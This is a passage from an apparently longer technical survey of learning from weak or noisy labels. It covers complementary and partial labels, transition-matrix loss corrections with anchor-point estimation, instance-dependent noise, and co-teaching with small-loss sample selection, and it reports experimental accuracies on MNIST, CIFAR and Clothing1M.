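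The zero-one loss is the simplest case. With four species, any prediction is wrong for three of the four possible answers, so the sum is always 3. The formula subtracts 3 if the prediction differs from the ruled-out species, leaving 0, and subtracts nothing if they match, leaving 3. When a classifier mistakes a lynx for a fox, the label is "not a fox" one time in three. The result is 3 in that case and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct loss of 1. The estimated error rate is therefore three times the share of photos on which the classifier predicts the ruled-out species. If that happens on 50 photos out of 1,000, the estimate is 15%.

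With 100 classes, a classifier with the same 15% error rate would predict the ruled-out class on only one or two photos in 1,000, and each additional such photo would raise the estimated error rate by 9.9 percentage points. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is almost useless with a sample of 1,000.

Cross-entropy behaves less neatly. Take a photo of a lynx for which the network gives lynx a probability of 0.6, cat 0.3, and fox and badger 0.05 each. The true loss is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$. The formula gives a different value for each of the three possible labels:

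| Label | Sum of the four losses | Three times the loss on the named species | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a cat | 7.71 | 3.61 | 4.09 |
| not a fox | 7.71 | 8.99 | −1.28 |
| not a badger | 7.71 | 8.99 | −1.28 |

The last column averages 0.51, as it should. But the photo has only one label, so training uses either 4.09 or −1.28 and relies on other lynx photos to average out the error.

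### Estimates below zero

A flexible network can fit each photo separately. Suppose it memorizes that one photo is labeled "not a fox", lowers the probability of fox to 0.001 and divides the rest equally among the other three species. The estimated loss for that photo is now −10.5, while the true loss is 1.10, because the network gives the correct species a probability of only about one third. The estimate falls without limit as the probability of fox approaches zero.

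Ishida and colleagues observed this on MNIST, with the ten digits as classes. With a linear model, the estimated risk fell below zero after about 100 passes through the data. Test accuracy peaked at about the same time, then slowly declined. With a small neural network, the estimate went negative much sooner and test accuracy dropped sharply.

The remedy extends the non-negative correction from PU learning. The part of the risk that comes from photos of class $k$ equals

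$$r_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),k)\big] - (K-1)\,\bar\pi_k\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar k}\big[\ell(f(x),k)\big],$$

where $\bar\pi_k$ is the share of photos labelled "not $k$" and $\mathbb{E}_{\bar k}$ the average over those photos. The corrected estimate replaces each negative $r_k$ by zero. PU learning needed this for one term only, because its confirmed positives supply the other. Complementary labels supply no clean term at all, so all $K$ need the safeguard.

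Ishida and colleagues also tried reversing the training step, as Kiryo and colleagues had done, but only for classes whose $r_k$ was negative in the current mini-batch. With neural networks, this version was the best of the three for most of training, and the uncorrected formula was the worst. With linear models on the digit, clothing and character images, the three did about equally well.

### The cost in accuracy

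In the 2017 experiments, a linear classifier learned from 500 MNIST images per class, each with one random complementary label. Accuracy fell from about 95% with three digits to about 88% with five and 56% to 59% with all ten, even though the larger tasks had more images.

Another experiment compared clean and complementary labels directly. For each example with a clean label, the researchers used $K-1$ examples with a complementary label, because it takes $K-1$ exclusions to identify one class. On a three-class set of waveforms, the two kinds of label did about equally well, with 85.3% accuracy from clean labels and 86.0% from complementary ones. On ten handwritten digits recorded with a pen, the clean labels gave 61.7% and nine times as many complementary ones gave only 41.1%. As the figure of 22 to 1 above suggests, this may be because nine examples with one exclusion each are less informative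 than one example with nine exclusions. Using both kinds together gave 66.9%. The combination also did better than either kind alone on nearly all the other sets, so complementary labels look more useful as a cheap supplement than as a replacement.

The 2018 experiments trained neural networks on four ten-class image datasets, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images and one complementary label per image. The method with reversed steps was more accurate than the 2017 method on all four: 88.1% against 79.3% on MNIST, 78.7% against 74.7% on pictures of clothing, 63.8% against 56.7% on cursive Japanese characters, and 36.8% against 33.4% on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Their formula allowed Ishida and colleagues to choose all settings with complementary labels alone. They did not report accuracy with clean labels, but ordinary training of comparable networks gives about 99% on MNIST and 91%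 on CIFAR-10.

### When annotators choose what to rule out

If volunteers may name any wrong species, the uniform assumption probably fails. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an annotator who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs and so tends to label a meerkat "not a monkey". The image's appearance matters too. A handwritten 3 looks more like an 8 than a 1, so people will more readily call it "not a 1" than "not an 8".

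The uniform formula can then fail completely. Suppose volunteers label every cat, lynx and fox "not a badger" because that is the easiest thing to say. A classifier that calls all three "lynx" never predicts "badger" on these photos, so its estimated error on them is zero. No other method could separate the three species from these labels either, because all three have the same label.

If volunteers rule out some classes more often than others, training can correct for this as long as their habits are known and not too extreme. Yu and colleagues describe these habits with a transition matrix $Q$, whose entry $Q_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ gets the label "not $j$". The diagonal is zero because nobody rules out the true class. During training, the network predicts the probabilities of the true classes, and an added layer uses $Q$ to convert them into probabilities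 of the complementary labels. Suppose the network gives lynx 0.7 and cat 0.3, and volunteers say "not a badger" for 80% of lynxes and 50% of cats. The layer then predicts that label with probability $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71$. Cross-entropy compares the layer's prediction with the label the volunteer gave. With enough data and an invertible matrix, the best classifier under this loss is also the best one for clean labels.

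Estimating the matrix requires some clean labels. Yu and colleagues take 5 or 10 images per class that are easy enough for their class to be certain. They train a separate network to predict the complementary labels and estimate the matrix from its predictions for those images. They tested three patterns of annotation, with ten classes in each data set. The percentages are test accuracies, and the last column gives results for the 2017 method of Ishida and colleagues, which assumes uniform labels.

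| Wrong classes named for each true class | Data | Clean labels | $Q$ known | $Q$ estimated | Uniformity assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, equally often | MNIST | 99.1 | 97.2 | 96.3 | 86.6 |
| All nine, some more often | MNIST | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 76.0 |
| Only three of the nine | MNIST | 99.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 29.1 |
| All nine, equally often | CIFAR-10 | 90.8 | 73.4 | 43.0 | 41.2 |
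| All nine, some more often | CIFAR-10 | 90.8 | 78.8 | 70.6 | 43.0 |
| Only three of the nine | CIFAR-10 | 90.8 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 18.1 |

Bias in which classes people rule out helps once the method accounts for it. If people rule out only three particular classes for a lynx, the class they rule out is good evidence of whether an animal is a lynx. Uniform labels are the easiest to guarantee but the least informative. On photographs from 100 classes, neither method learned anything from uniform labels. When each class had only five possible complementary labels, the method with an estimated matrix reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 69.6% with clean labels.

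Results depend a lot on the training set-up. On CIFAR-10 with uniform labels, Yu and colleagues' method scored 73.4% in their own test but 30.8% when Ishida and colleagues reran it in 2018 with a different network and no clean data for choosing the settings.

Ishida and colleagues also raise the practical objection that annotators who choose which classes to rule out may name ones so obviously wrong that the labels are worthless, and a project would have to pay them extra for difficult exclusions. $Q$ depends only on classes, so it cannot represent a volunteer who rules out "cat" for a sharp photo of a lynx but not for a blurred one.

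### Several exclusions for one example

A volunteer who can rule out the badger can often rule out the fox as well. Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, allow any number of exclusions $s$ from 1 to $K-1$. They assume that the number does not depend on the photo, and that every set of $s$ wrong classes is equally likely. For a photo whose label rules out the set $\bar Y$, the loss becomes

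$$\sum_{k \notin \bar Y} \ell(f(x),k) - \frac{K-1-s}{s}\sum_{k \in \bar Y}\ell(f(x),k).$$

With four species, the weight on each ruled-out class is −2 when annotators rule out one species, −1/2 when they rule out two and 0 when they rule out three. With three ruled out, the formula is the ordinary loss on a clean label. The negative weight that causes the overfitting moves toward zero as annotators rule out more species.

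One could also split a photo with several excluded classes into copies that each exclude one class, then use the older methods, but this loses information. If a label rules out five of ten classes, each of the remaining five has a one-in-five chance of being the true class before anyone looks at the photo, whereas each copy leaves nine possible classes.

Feng and colleagues found that the choice of loss matters more than this. In their CIFAR-10 test, where labels ruled out about half of the ten classes on average, the unbiased formula with cross-entropy reached only 18.0% with one network and 44.9% with another. Losses with an upper limit did much better, at 60% to 72%. The best results, 75.4% and 75.8%, came from a simple replacement for the formula,

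$$-\log \sum_{k \notin \bar Y} p_k(x),$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. It asks only that the network put its probability on the classes still in play, and gives more weight to photos where the network has not yet done so. It contains no negative term, so it needs no correction, but it is no longer an unbiased estimate of the risk. For a single uniform exclusion it is the same, up to a constant, as the matrix method of Yu and colleagues. Splitting the labels and then applying the matrix method came close to it with one of the two networks (75.2%).

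### Wrong exclusions

All these methods assume that the ruled-out class really is wrong, and the factor $K-1$ makes them very sensitive to labels that violate this assumption. If 10% of the labels rule out the true species, a perfect classifier predicts the ruled-out species on 10% of the photos. The formula then puts its error rate at 30% for four species and 90% for ten. With ten species, 90% is also the error rate of random guessing, and the labels are no better than ones chosen at random, which would also rule out the true species 10% of the time.

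Asking volunteers yes-or-no questions about randomly chosen classes limits the number of wrong complementary labels, because with ten classes only one question in ten is about the true class. If volunteers wrongly answer "no" to 20% of the questions about the true class and make no other mistakes, only about 2% of the complementary labels are wrong. Even so, the error estimated from these labels for a perfect classifier is about 20%.

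*CLImage* (2023) presents a collection of images with complementary labels from human annotators. Removing the wrong labels from two sets of photographs eliminated the shortfall on human labels for every algorithm tested, and the paper concludes that wrong labels are the main obstacle to using these methods in practice. Its appendix also summarizes 2022 work by Ishiguro and colleagues, who proposed five losses meant to tolerate an inaccurate transition matrix. Their results extend to wrong complementary labels.

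### One class at a time

Later work by the team reconnects complementary labels with PU learning. In *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited*, Wang, Ishida and colleagues (2023) start from crowdsourcing in which annotators judge one class at a time, over several rounds. They assume that every photo not showing class $k$ has the same chance $c_k$ of getting the label "not $k$". This chance may differ between classes, and a photo may get no labels or several.

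For each class, the photos labelled "not $k$" are then a random sample of the negatives, and the whole collection is the unlabelled pool. This is PU learning with the two sides exchanged. If $f_k$ is the network's score for class $k$, $\ell(f_k)$ the loss when the photo shows $k$, and $\ell(-f_k)$ the loss when it does not, the risk for that class is

$$R_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_k)\big] + (1-\pi_k)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{not } k}\big[\ell(-f_k) - \ell(f_k)\big],$$

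where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the population. The total risk is the sum over all classes, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The method needs neither uniform labels nor clean examples. It does need the class priors, and estimating those from the data requires an assumption of the same kind as in PU learning. The estimate can again fall below zero, so Wang and colleagues correct it. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on artificial and real-world data.

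This setting is realistic if a platform picks the questions. If volunteers choose which class to rule out, they will surely label a badger "not a cat" more often than they will a lynx, which violates the assumption that every wrong class is equally likely to be ruled out. Yu and colleagues' matrix allows for such differences but requires some clean labels.

### Partial labels

A partial label is a set of candidate classes, one of which is correct. A complementary label is an extreme case with $K-1$ candidates. For example, "not a badger" is the partial label {cat, lynx, fox}. The logarithmic loss above works for any candidate set. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) combines partial and complementary labels. An annotator says whether the true class is in a random set of classes. A "yes" makes that set the candidate set, a "no" rules out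 every class in it, and one risk formula covers both answers.

To learn from candidate sets, a network has to work out which candidate is the true one. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*, do this while the network trains, whereas most earlier methods solved a separate, computationally demanding optimization problem. Say a photo has the candidates cat and lynx. Training begins with half the weight on each. If the network later gives lynx a probability of 0.4 and cat 0.2, the weights become two thirds and one third, and the next training step uses the sum of the two losses with those weights. As the network becomes more certain, the weight concentrates on one candidate. With cross-entropy, a step with these weights updates the network exactly as a step on the logarithmic loss of Feng and colleagues would.

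The network uses other photos to learn which candidate label is correct. Photos of lynxes have the candidates {cat, lynx}, {fox, lynx} and {lynx, badger}, and only "lynx" is in all of them. If every photo of a cat or a lynx has the candidates {cat, lynx}, a network that swaps the two species fits the labels just as well as a correct one. The procedure will still end with confident weights, but they will reflect only the network's early guesses.

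According to *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020), no earlier method came with a model of how the candidate sets arise, so it was long unclear why a method worked on one data set and might fail on another. The paper supplies such a model and two methods with guarantees. As the data grow, the first method's risk estimate approaches the true risk, and the second method's classifier approaches the best one. Users can also check whether their own candidate sets fit the model.

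The core of such a guarantee is a short calculation. Assume that a candidate set $S$ is equally likely whichever of its members is the true class. Then the set adds nothing beyond excluding the other classes, and the probability that candidate $k$ is the true one is

$$P(y = k \mid x, S) = \frac{\eta_k(x)}{\sum_{j \in S}\eta_j(x)}.$$

Weighting the candidates' losses by these probabilities gives the true risk. The progressive method uses the same weights but replaces the unknown $\eta_k$ with the network's current estimates, so poor initial estimates can still lead to a poor classifier.

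Random questions satisfy the assumption, because "Is it a cat or a fox?" gets a "yes" whether the animal is a cat or a fox. Labels from a person who narrows down the options on their own may not satisfy it. For example, a radiologist might write "pneumonia or bronchitis" for nearly every faint pneumonia but recognize most cases of bronchitis at once. Her label is much stronger evidence of pneumonia than the formula assumes. If she leaves the true disease off the list because she has never seen it, the formula gives it a probability of zero.

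## Modelling how labels were corrupted

In many data sets, every example has exactly one label, and some of the labels are wrong. One way to handle this label noise is to assume that each class is mistaken for each other class with a fixed probability. If a hospital knows these probabilities for the person who labels its data, it can correct for the errors during training without finding out which labels are wrong.

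### The transition matrix

The transition matrix $T$ holds these probabilities. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ carries the label $j$, so each row adds up to 1. Suppose the reader calls 30% of pneumonias healthy and 10% of healthy lungs pneumonia. With pneumonia as class 1, the matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Among patients with a certain kind of unclear X-ray, 60% have pneumonia. The reader labels such an X-ray "pneumonia" with probability $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. A classifier trained on the reader's labels learns this probability and predicts "healthy", although pneumonia is more likely. It predicts "pneumonia" only when the true probability exceeds two thirds instead of one half, and more labels from the same reader will not correct this threshold. A hospital that knows the matrix can recover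 the true probability as $(0.46 - 0.1)/0.6 = 0.6$.

### Two ways to correct the loss

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, built this calculation into neural network training. The work came mostly from Australia, but the RIKEN team's later papers start from it.

Their backward correction multiplies the vector of losses, one for each possible answer, by the inverse matrix $T^{-1}$. With the matrix above, an image labelled "pneumonia" gets 1.5 times the loss for pneumonia minus 0.5 times the loss for healthy. An image labelled "healthy" gets 1.17 times the loss for healthy minus 0.17 times the loss for pneumonia. An image of true pneumonia is labelled "pneumonia" 70% of the time and "healthy" 30% of the time, so the healthy terms cancel on average, and the average loss equals the ordinary loss on a clean label. The corrected loss is therefore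 unbiased for any loss function, as long as $T$ has an inverse. If $T$ is the matrix of uniform complementary labels, the result is the formula of Ishida and colleagues. The negative weights in backward correction cause the same trouble as they do in that formula.

The forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the predictions. It adds the layer that Yu and colleagues later used for complementary labels, which here uses $T$ to convert the network's class probabilities $p_i(x)$ into label probabilities. For an image with the reader's label $\tilde y$, cross-entropy then equals

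$$-\log \sum_{i} T_{i\tilde y}\, p_i(x).$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is smallest when the converted probabilities match the probabilities of the corrupted labels for each input. If $T$ is invertible, only the true class probabilities can produce that match, so the classifier is consistent. This guarantee is weaker than unbiasedness because it covers only the best classifier, not the estimated risk of any other.

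Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections by changing labels to a similar class, such as 3 to 8 in MNIST or truck to automobile in CIFAR-10. With 20% of the labels in the affected classes changed, ordinary training lost little accuracy on MNIST (97.5%, against 97.9% without added noise) or CIFAR-10 (89.0% against 90.1%). With 60% changed, its accuracy fell sharply. The table gives test accuracies in percent at the 60% level.

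| Data | No added noise | No correction | Backward, $T$ known | Backward, $T$ estimated | Forward, $T$ known | Forward, $T$ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 67.4 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 66.7 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 18.5 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

Given the true matrix, the forward correction removes nearly all the damage from label noise, even on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. It usually beats the backward correction, which Patrini and colleagues attribute to numerical problems rather than statistical ones. With the estimated matrix, however, correction worked no better on CIFAR-100 than training without it. They ran each CIFAR experiment only once, but gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

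### Anchor points

Patrini and colleagues estimate the matrix without clean labels by using anchor points, which are examples that certainly belong to one class. If an X-ray certainly shows pneumonia, the chance that the reader labels it "healthy" is the top right entry of $T$. One anchor point per class therefore gives the whole matrix.

The hospital doesn't know which images are anchor points, so it first trains a network on the reader's labels. It then takes the image with the highest predicted probability of the label "pneumonia" and uses the network's output for that image as the first row of $T$. This assumes that the data contain anchor points and that the network accurately estimates the probabilities of the noisy labels. Patrini and colleagues concede that the second assumption is harder to justify.

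If the clearest pneumonias in the archive are only 90% certain, the procedure estimates $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.64$ instead of 0.7. The corrected classifier then predicts pneumonia above a probability of 45% instead of 50%, which is a mild error. The error can be worse with more classes. In a five-class example from *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a 2% change in the matrix, spread over two entries, moves the most probable class from the fourth to the third.

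When some examples have both noisy and clean labels, researchers can estimate the noise matrix by counting the labelling errors directly, without anchor points. Patrini and colleagues did this on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs in 14 classes with real labelling errors, of which 50,000 also have clean labels. Ordinary training on the million noisy labels gave 68.9% accuracy, and the forward correction gave 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.2%, and starting that training from the forward-corrected network gave 80.4%. The clean labels improved accuracy far more as training data than as a way to estimate the matrix, though first training on the noisy images still added about five points.

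### Better estimates of the matrix

The team and its collaborators then spent several years working on how to estimate the matrix. *Recent Advances in Robust Machine Learning* (Sugiyama, 2022) lists their approaches in order. The earliest, from 2018, uses human judgment to "mask" the matrix, ruling out confusions that nobody would make, such as calling a truck a cat.

Xia and colleagues tried to do without anchor points. Their method, T-revision, starts from the usual estimate, taken at the images that most resemble anchor points. It then adds an adjustable correction $\Delta T$ to the matrix and trains it along with the classifier. The loss uses importance weights in place of the inverse matrix. Each labelled image counts in proportion to

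$$\frac{p_{\tilde y}(x)}{\sum_i T_{i\tilde y}\, p_i(x)},$$

the probability that the class is $\tilde y$ divided by the probability that the label is. For the unclear X-ray, the label "pneumonia" gets a weight of $0.6/0.46 = 1.30$ and "healthy" gets $0.4/0.54 = 0.74$. The reader's 46 to 54 split thus turns back into 60 to 40, and no weight is ever negative.

In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly changed labels to other classes and removed the likely anchor points, the images whose class was most certain, which made up 20% of each class in the CIFAR sets. With half of the labels wrong, the removal lowered the accuracy of forward correction from 77.9% to 74.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.7% to 39.3% on CIFAR-100. T-revision reached 81.6% and 44.8% without these images, and 83.4% and 50.2% with them. It therefore helps whether or not anchor points exist, but is more accurate when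 they do. The paper does not prove that the revised matrix is the true one. Its theorem bounds the sampling error of the weighted loss, and its argument for adjusting $T$ is the heuristic that a good matrix should make the risk small.

In *Dual T*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) attributed the problem to the network's probabilities, which are overconfident once the network has partly memorized the noisy labels. For its clearest case, the network may give the label "pneumonia" a probability of 95% when the reader would choose that label only 70% of the time. Counting is more reliable, so they split the matrix into two factors, the network's output at the anchor points and a count of how often the reader's label agrees with the class the network predicts.

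Suppose the network gives its clearest pneumonia image a 95% probability of pneumonia, and the reader wrote "pneumonia" on 72% of the images that the network calls pneumonia and on 12% of those it calls healthy. The estimate becomes $0.95 \times 0.72 + 0.05 \times 0.12 = 0.69$, close to the true 0.7, whereas the old method would have given 0.95. The proof that this reduces the error assumes that the two new errors add up to less than the old one, so the experiments are better evidence. The estimates improved on every data set except CIFAR-100 with small samples, where each class had too few images for reliable counts. On pictures of clothing, with 45% of each class labelled as one particular other class, the accuracy of the forward correction rose from 82.5% to 91.9%. On Clothing1M, the forward correction and T-revision each gained less than half a point. Two methods that use the matrix to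 discard suspect examples gained 2.6 and 4.2 points but still did worse than ordinary training. T-revision with the new estimate did best there, scoring 71.5% against 69.0% for ordinary training, with no clean labels for either.

*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains the matrix and the classifier in a single stage. In the hospital, the chance of the label "pneumonia" runs from 10% for lungs that are certainly healthy to 70% for lungs that certainly have pneumonia. If no image were certain, a matrix with a range of 5% to 80% could explain the same labels. The method penalizes the volume that the matrix spans, so it selects the smallest one that fits the labels. That is the true matrix if the images cover a wide enough variety of class mixtures. With three or more classes, this condition can hold without anchor points, but with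 two classes it still requires them. Reported accuracies also depend on the training set-up. When Li and colleagues reran T-revision on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels wrong, it scored about 74%, against 77% to 82% for its two versions in the original paper, even though Li and colleagues had removed fewer of the easy images.

A network can memorize noisy labels even when it is trained with the correct transition matrix. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) builds on the fact that noisy labels set a minimum on the risk. Suppose 40% of patients have pneumonia and every X-ray shows clearly whether the patient has it. The best possible classifier then has an average forward-corrected loss of about 0.44, because the reader's mistakes are unpredictable. A network that memorizes every label can push the training loss down to about 0.19. The paper proposes a lower limit on the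 training loss, much like the one that Kiryo and colleagues set for positive-unlabeled learning. The *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) still trains through a transition matrix first, then blends the network's predictions with the given labels to repair the data set.

### Errors that depend on the example

All of this assumes that the same matrix applies to every image of a class. In practice, the reader misses faint pneumonias more often than obvious ones, so the noise is instance-dependent and each image has its own matrix, $T(x)$.

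The reader's labels alone cannot determine it. Let $\eta$ be the true probability of pneumonia for a certain kind of image, $a$ the reader's chance of missing it there and $b$ the chance of a false alarm. The labels reveal only one number,

$$\tilde\eta = (1-a)\,\eta + b\,(1-\eta).$$

A 0.46 probability of a positive label fits the unclear case above, with $\eta=0.6$, $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$. It also fits a definite case of pneumonia that the reader misses 54% of the time, or a healthy lung that the reader wrongly labels as pneumonia 46% of the time. More labels of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.46 more precise but would not distinguish these cases. When noise depends only on the class, thousands of different images share the same $a$ and $b$, which is why anchor points can determine both values.

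Sugiyama calls the estimation of $T(x)$ "extremely challenging" and describes the team's solutions as heuristic. Each of them adds an assumption or some extra data:

- Part-dependence assumes that an image is a combination of parts, such as patches of lung with a certain texture, and that each part has its own matrix. The image's matrix is then a weighted average of a few shared ones, which leaves far fewer unknowns.
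- Manifold regularization assumes that similar images have similar matrices.
- Confidence scores ask for the probability that a given label is correct. If the label "pneumonia" is right 91% of the time for the unclear X-ray and "healthy" 67% of the time, then $0.46 \times 0.91 + 0.54 \times 0.33$ gives back the true 0.6.

The first two methods fail on faint pneumonias that the reader always calls healthy. The network would learn to predict "healthy" for them, so a search for anchor points among the likely pneumonias would miss these cases, and their nearest neighbours would have the same wrong labels. Confidence scores help only if the reader doubts these cases, because the correction changes almost nothing when the reported confidence is near 100%.

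A small trusted set avoids this weakness if it contains some of the faint cases. In *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026), a classifier and a function that corrects labels train each other, and a small clean data set keeps their errors from accumulating. A random sample of clean labels is enough to estimate the class-wide matrix, but when errors depend on the example, somebody has to check examples of every kind on which the errors differ. The same is true of a weak model's labels, because its mistakes also depend on the example.

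### When ignoring the noise is enough

Patrini and colleagues' results at 20% noise already suggested that plain training can survive a good deal of noise. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, worked out when that happens, for noise of any kind, including instance-dependent noise. With two classes, they measure how much of the signal is left in the labels of an image by

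$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta - 1/2}{\eta - 1/2},\; 0\right\}.$$

Under the earlier matrix, an X-ray with a 90% chance of pneumonia is labelled pneumonia 64% of the time, so the ratio is $0.14/0.4 = 0.35$. Plain training gets this image right, though it needs more data than with clean labels. The unclear X-ray has a 60% chance of pneumonia but gets that label only 46% of the time. These probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half, so the ratio is zero.

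Let $\epsilon$ be the share of images where little or no signal is left. With enough data, plain training has an error at most $\epsilon$ above the best possible. With $K$ classes, no method trained only on noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below $\epsilon(K-1)/K$. If the faint pneumonias make up 20% of the archive, plain training gets all of them wrong, and with two classes the lowest excess error any method can guarantee is 10%. Achieving 10% would require knowing which images are affected and guessing their labels at random.

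The bound covers every kind of noise, so it does not contradict the loss corrections. They can do better because they add the assumption that one matrix holds for all images. If that assumption is true, the forward correction repairs the decisions on images between one half and two thirds, which plain training never does.

Zhu and colleagues also worked out when $\epsilon$ is zero. If every image clearly belongs to one class, plain training reaches the best classifier exactly when the correct label is the most common one for each image. With ten classes, up to 90% of the labels can then be wrong. This explains the jump between 20% and 60% in the experiments of Patrini and colleagues, because at 60% the wrong label had become the most common. If images can be ambiguous, only symmetric noise is harmless for every distribution.

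These results apply to classifiers that do not overfit, but large networks trained from scratch on noisy labels do overfit. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the noisy labels only to fit a linear classifier on the outputs of DINOv2, a large image model that its developers trained without labels. They do not correct for the label noise. They tested this method on CIFAR-N, which replaces the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with those of human annotators. The table compares their method with ProMix, the strongest of the four specialized methods they took from the benchmark's leaderboard.

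| Human labels | Plain linear classifier on DINOv2 | ProMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three annotators combined | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one annotator | 98.7 to 98.8 | 97.4 to 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10, "Worst" set, 40% wrong | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.2 | 73.8 |

The comparison favours the plain method because DINOv2 learned from a vast collection of other images, so the lead of about nine points on CIFAR-100 probably reflects DINOv2's features more than label noise. Stronger evidence comes from raising the noise level. When Zhu and colleagues did this, accuracy stayed nearly flat with all three pretrained feature extractors they tried, while a network trained from scratch got steadily worse. The plain method lost to ProMix once, on the noisiest labels, and even there they estimate that the most likely human label is wrong for at most about 4% of images. People often mislabel small photographs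 of animals and vehicles, but their mistakes seldom outnumber the correct answers for the same kind of picture.

Label noise can still do harm when the features are good. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) tests simple classifiers trained on the intermediate layers of a pretrained network, scoring them on images from a different source than the training data. Plain training on the noisy labels gave 83.2%. Keeping only the labels that were probably right, and treating the other images as unlabelled, gave 85.2%.

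## Co-teaching and the selection of probably correct labels

Training only on the labels that are probably correct, as in that last experiment, removes the need to estimate a transition matrix. But the hospital then has to identify those labels without paying a second reader. Most methods for this rely on the order in which neural networks learn.

### Why a low loss suggests a correct label

A large network can eventually fit any labels, even random ones, but it fits some sooner than others. When some labels are wrong, the network's accuracy on new images usually rises to a high level as it learns patterns that many images share, then slowly declines as it memorizes individual images whose labels contradict those patterns. Arpit and colleagues described this memorization effect in 2017.

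*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) explains why a network fits correct labels before wrong ones by looking at gradients, which determine how each training example adjusts the network. Correct labels on similar images all adjust the network in the same direction. Early in training, each label has about equal influence, so the correct labels dominate if they are in the majority. Once the network fits them, their gradients shrink and the wrong labels dominate.

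If the reader who calls 30% of pneumonias healthy labels 1,000 similar X-rays of pneumonia, about 700 labels will be correct and 300 wrong. With cross-entropy, each label pushes the network toward predicting it, with a strength proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to that label. The pushes from the correct and wrong labels balance when the network gives pneumonia a probability of 70%, because $700 \times 0.3 = 300 \times 0.7$. A network that could not tell the images apart would stay there, but a large network can use details such as the position of a cable to learn the 300 wrong labels one by one. Before that happens, each correct label has a loss of $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$ and each wrong one a loss of $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$. Small-loss selection uses this gap by training on the examples with the lowest loss and dropping the rest.

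If the reader called 70% of these pneumonias healthy, the wrong labels would have the lower loss. *Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Gui and colleagues that the small-loss criterion needs a diagonally dominant transition matrix, which roughly means that the correct label must be the most common one within every class.

According to *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024), Liu and colleagues first proved in 2020 that linear models learn clean examples faster. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), co-written by researchers at RIKEN AIP, extends the proof to a two-layer network. Each artificial image has one patch with a pattern that identifies the class and one patch of random noise, and labels flip at random with a probability below one half. In the first stage of training, the network fits every correct label and assigns every mislabelled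 image to its true class, so ranking by loss separates the two groups perfectly. In the second stage, it fits some wrong labels by memorizing the random patches. Its error rate on test images that reuse those patches is at least half the smaller flip rate, or 5% if an annotator mislabels 30% of one class and 10% of the other. The proof leaves out much of what makes selection difficult in practice, because every image of a class has the same pattern and none is unusual or hard.

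### From one network to two

The simplest version of small-loss selection uses one network, which trains on the examples that have the lowest loss under its own predictions. If a mislabelled X-ray has a low loss early on, the network trains on it, which lowers its loss further and makes it more likely to be selected again. A correctly labelled X-ray with a high loss is left out of training, so its loss tends to stay high and it is likely to be left out again.

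*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) used a second network to break this cycle. The team included researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, RIKEN, the company 4Paradigm, Stanford and the University of Tokyo. They took the idea of using two models from co-training, a 1998 method for data with few labels, in which two classifiers learn from different descriptions of each example. Co-teaching instead gives both networks the same images and relies on their different random starting values to make them differ.

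With mini-batches of 128 images and half of the labels wrong, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Set up two networks, $f$ and $g$, with the same architecture and different random starting values. Set the share of images to drop, $\tau$, to the noise rate of 0.5.
2. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the data), shuffle the images and divide them into mini-batches. CIFAR-10's 50,000 images make about 390.
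3. For each batch, compute the loss of $f$ on all 128 images and list those with the lowest loss, up to the current share $R$. Make a second list in the same way from the losses of $g$.
4. Train $f$ for one step on the list from $g$, and $g$ for one step on the list from $f$. Neither network learns from images outside the list it receives.
5. After epoch $T$, reset the share to $R(T) = 1 - \min\{(T/T_k)\,\tau,\ \tau\}$, with $T_k = 10$.

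Each list therefore has all 128 images in the first epoch, 122 in the second, 96 in the sixth and 64 from the eleventh to the 200th and last. The networks can use every image in the early epochs because they are unlikely to memorize labels then, but the lists have to shrink before the networks start to fit the wrong labels.

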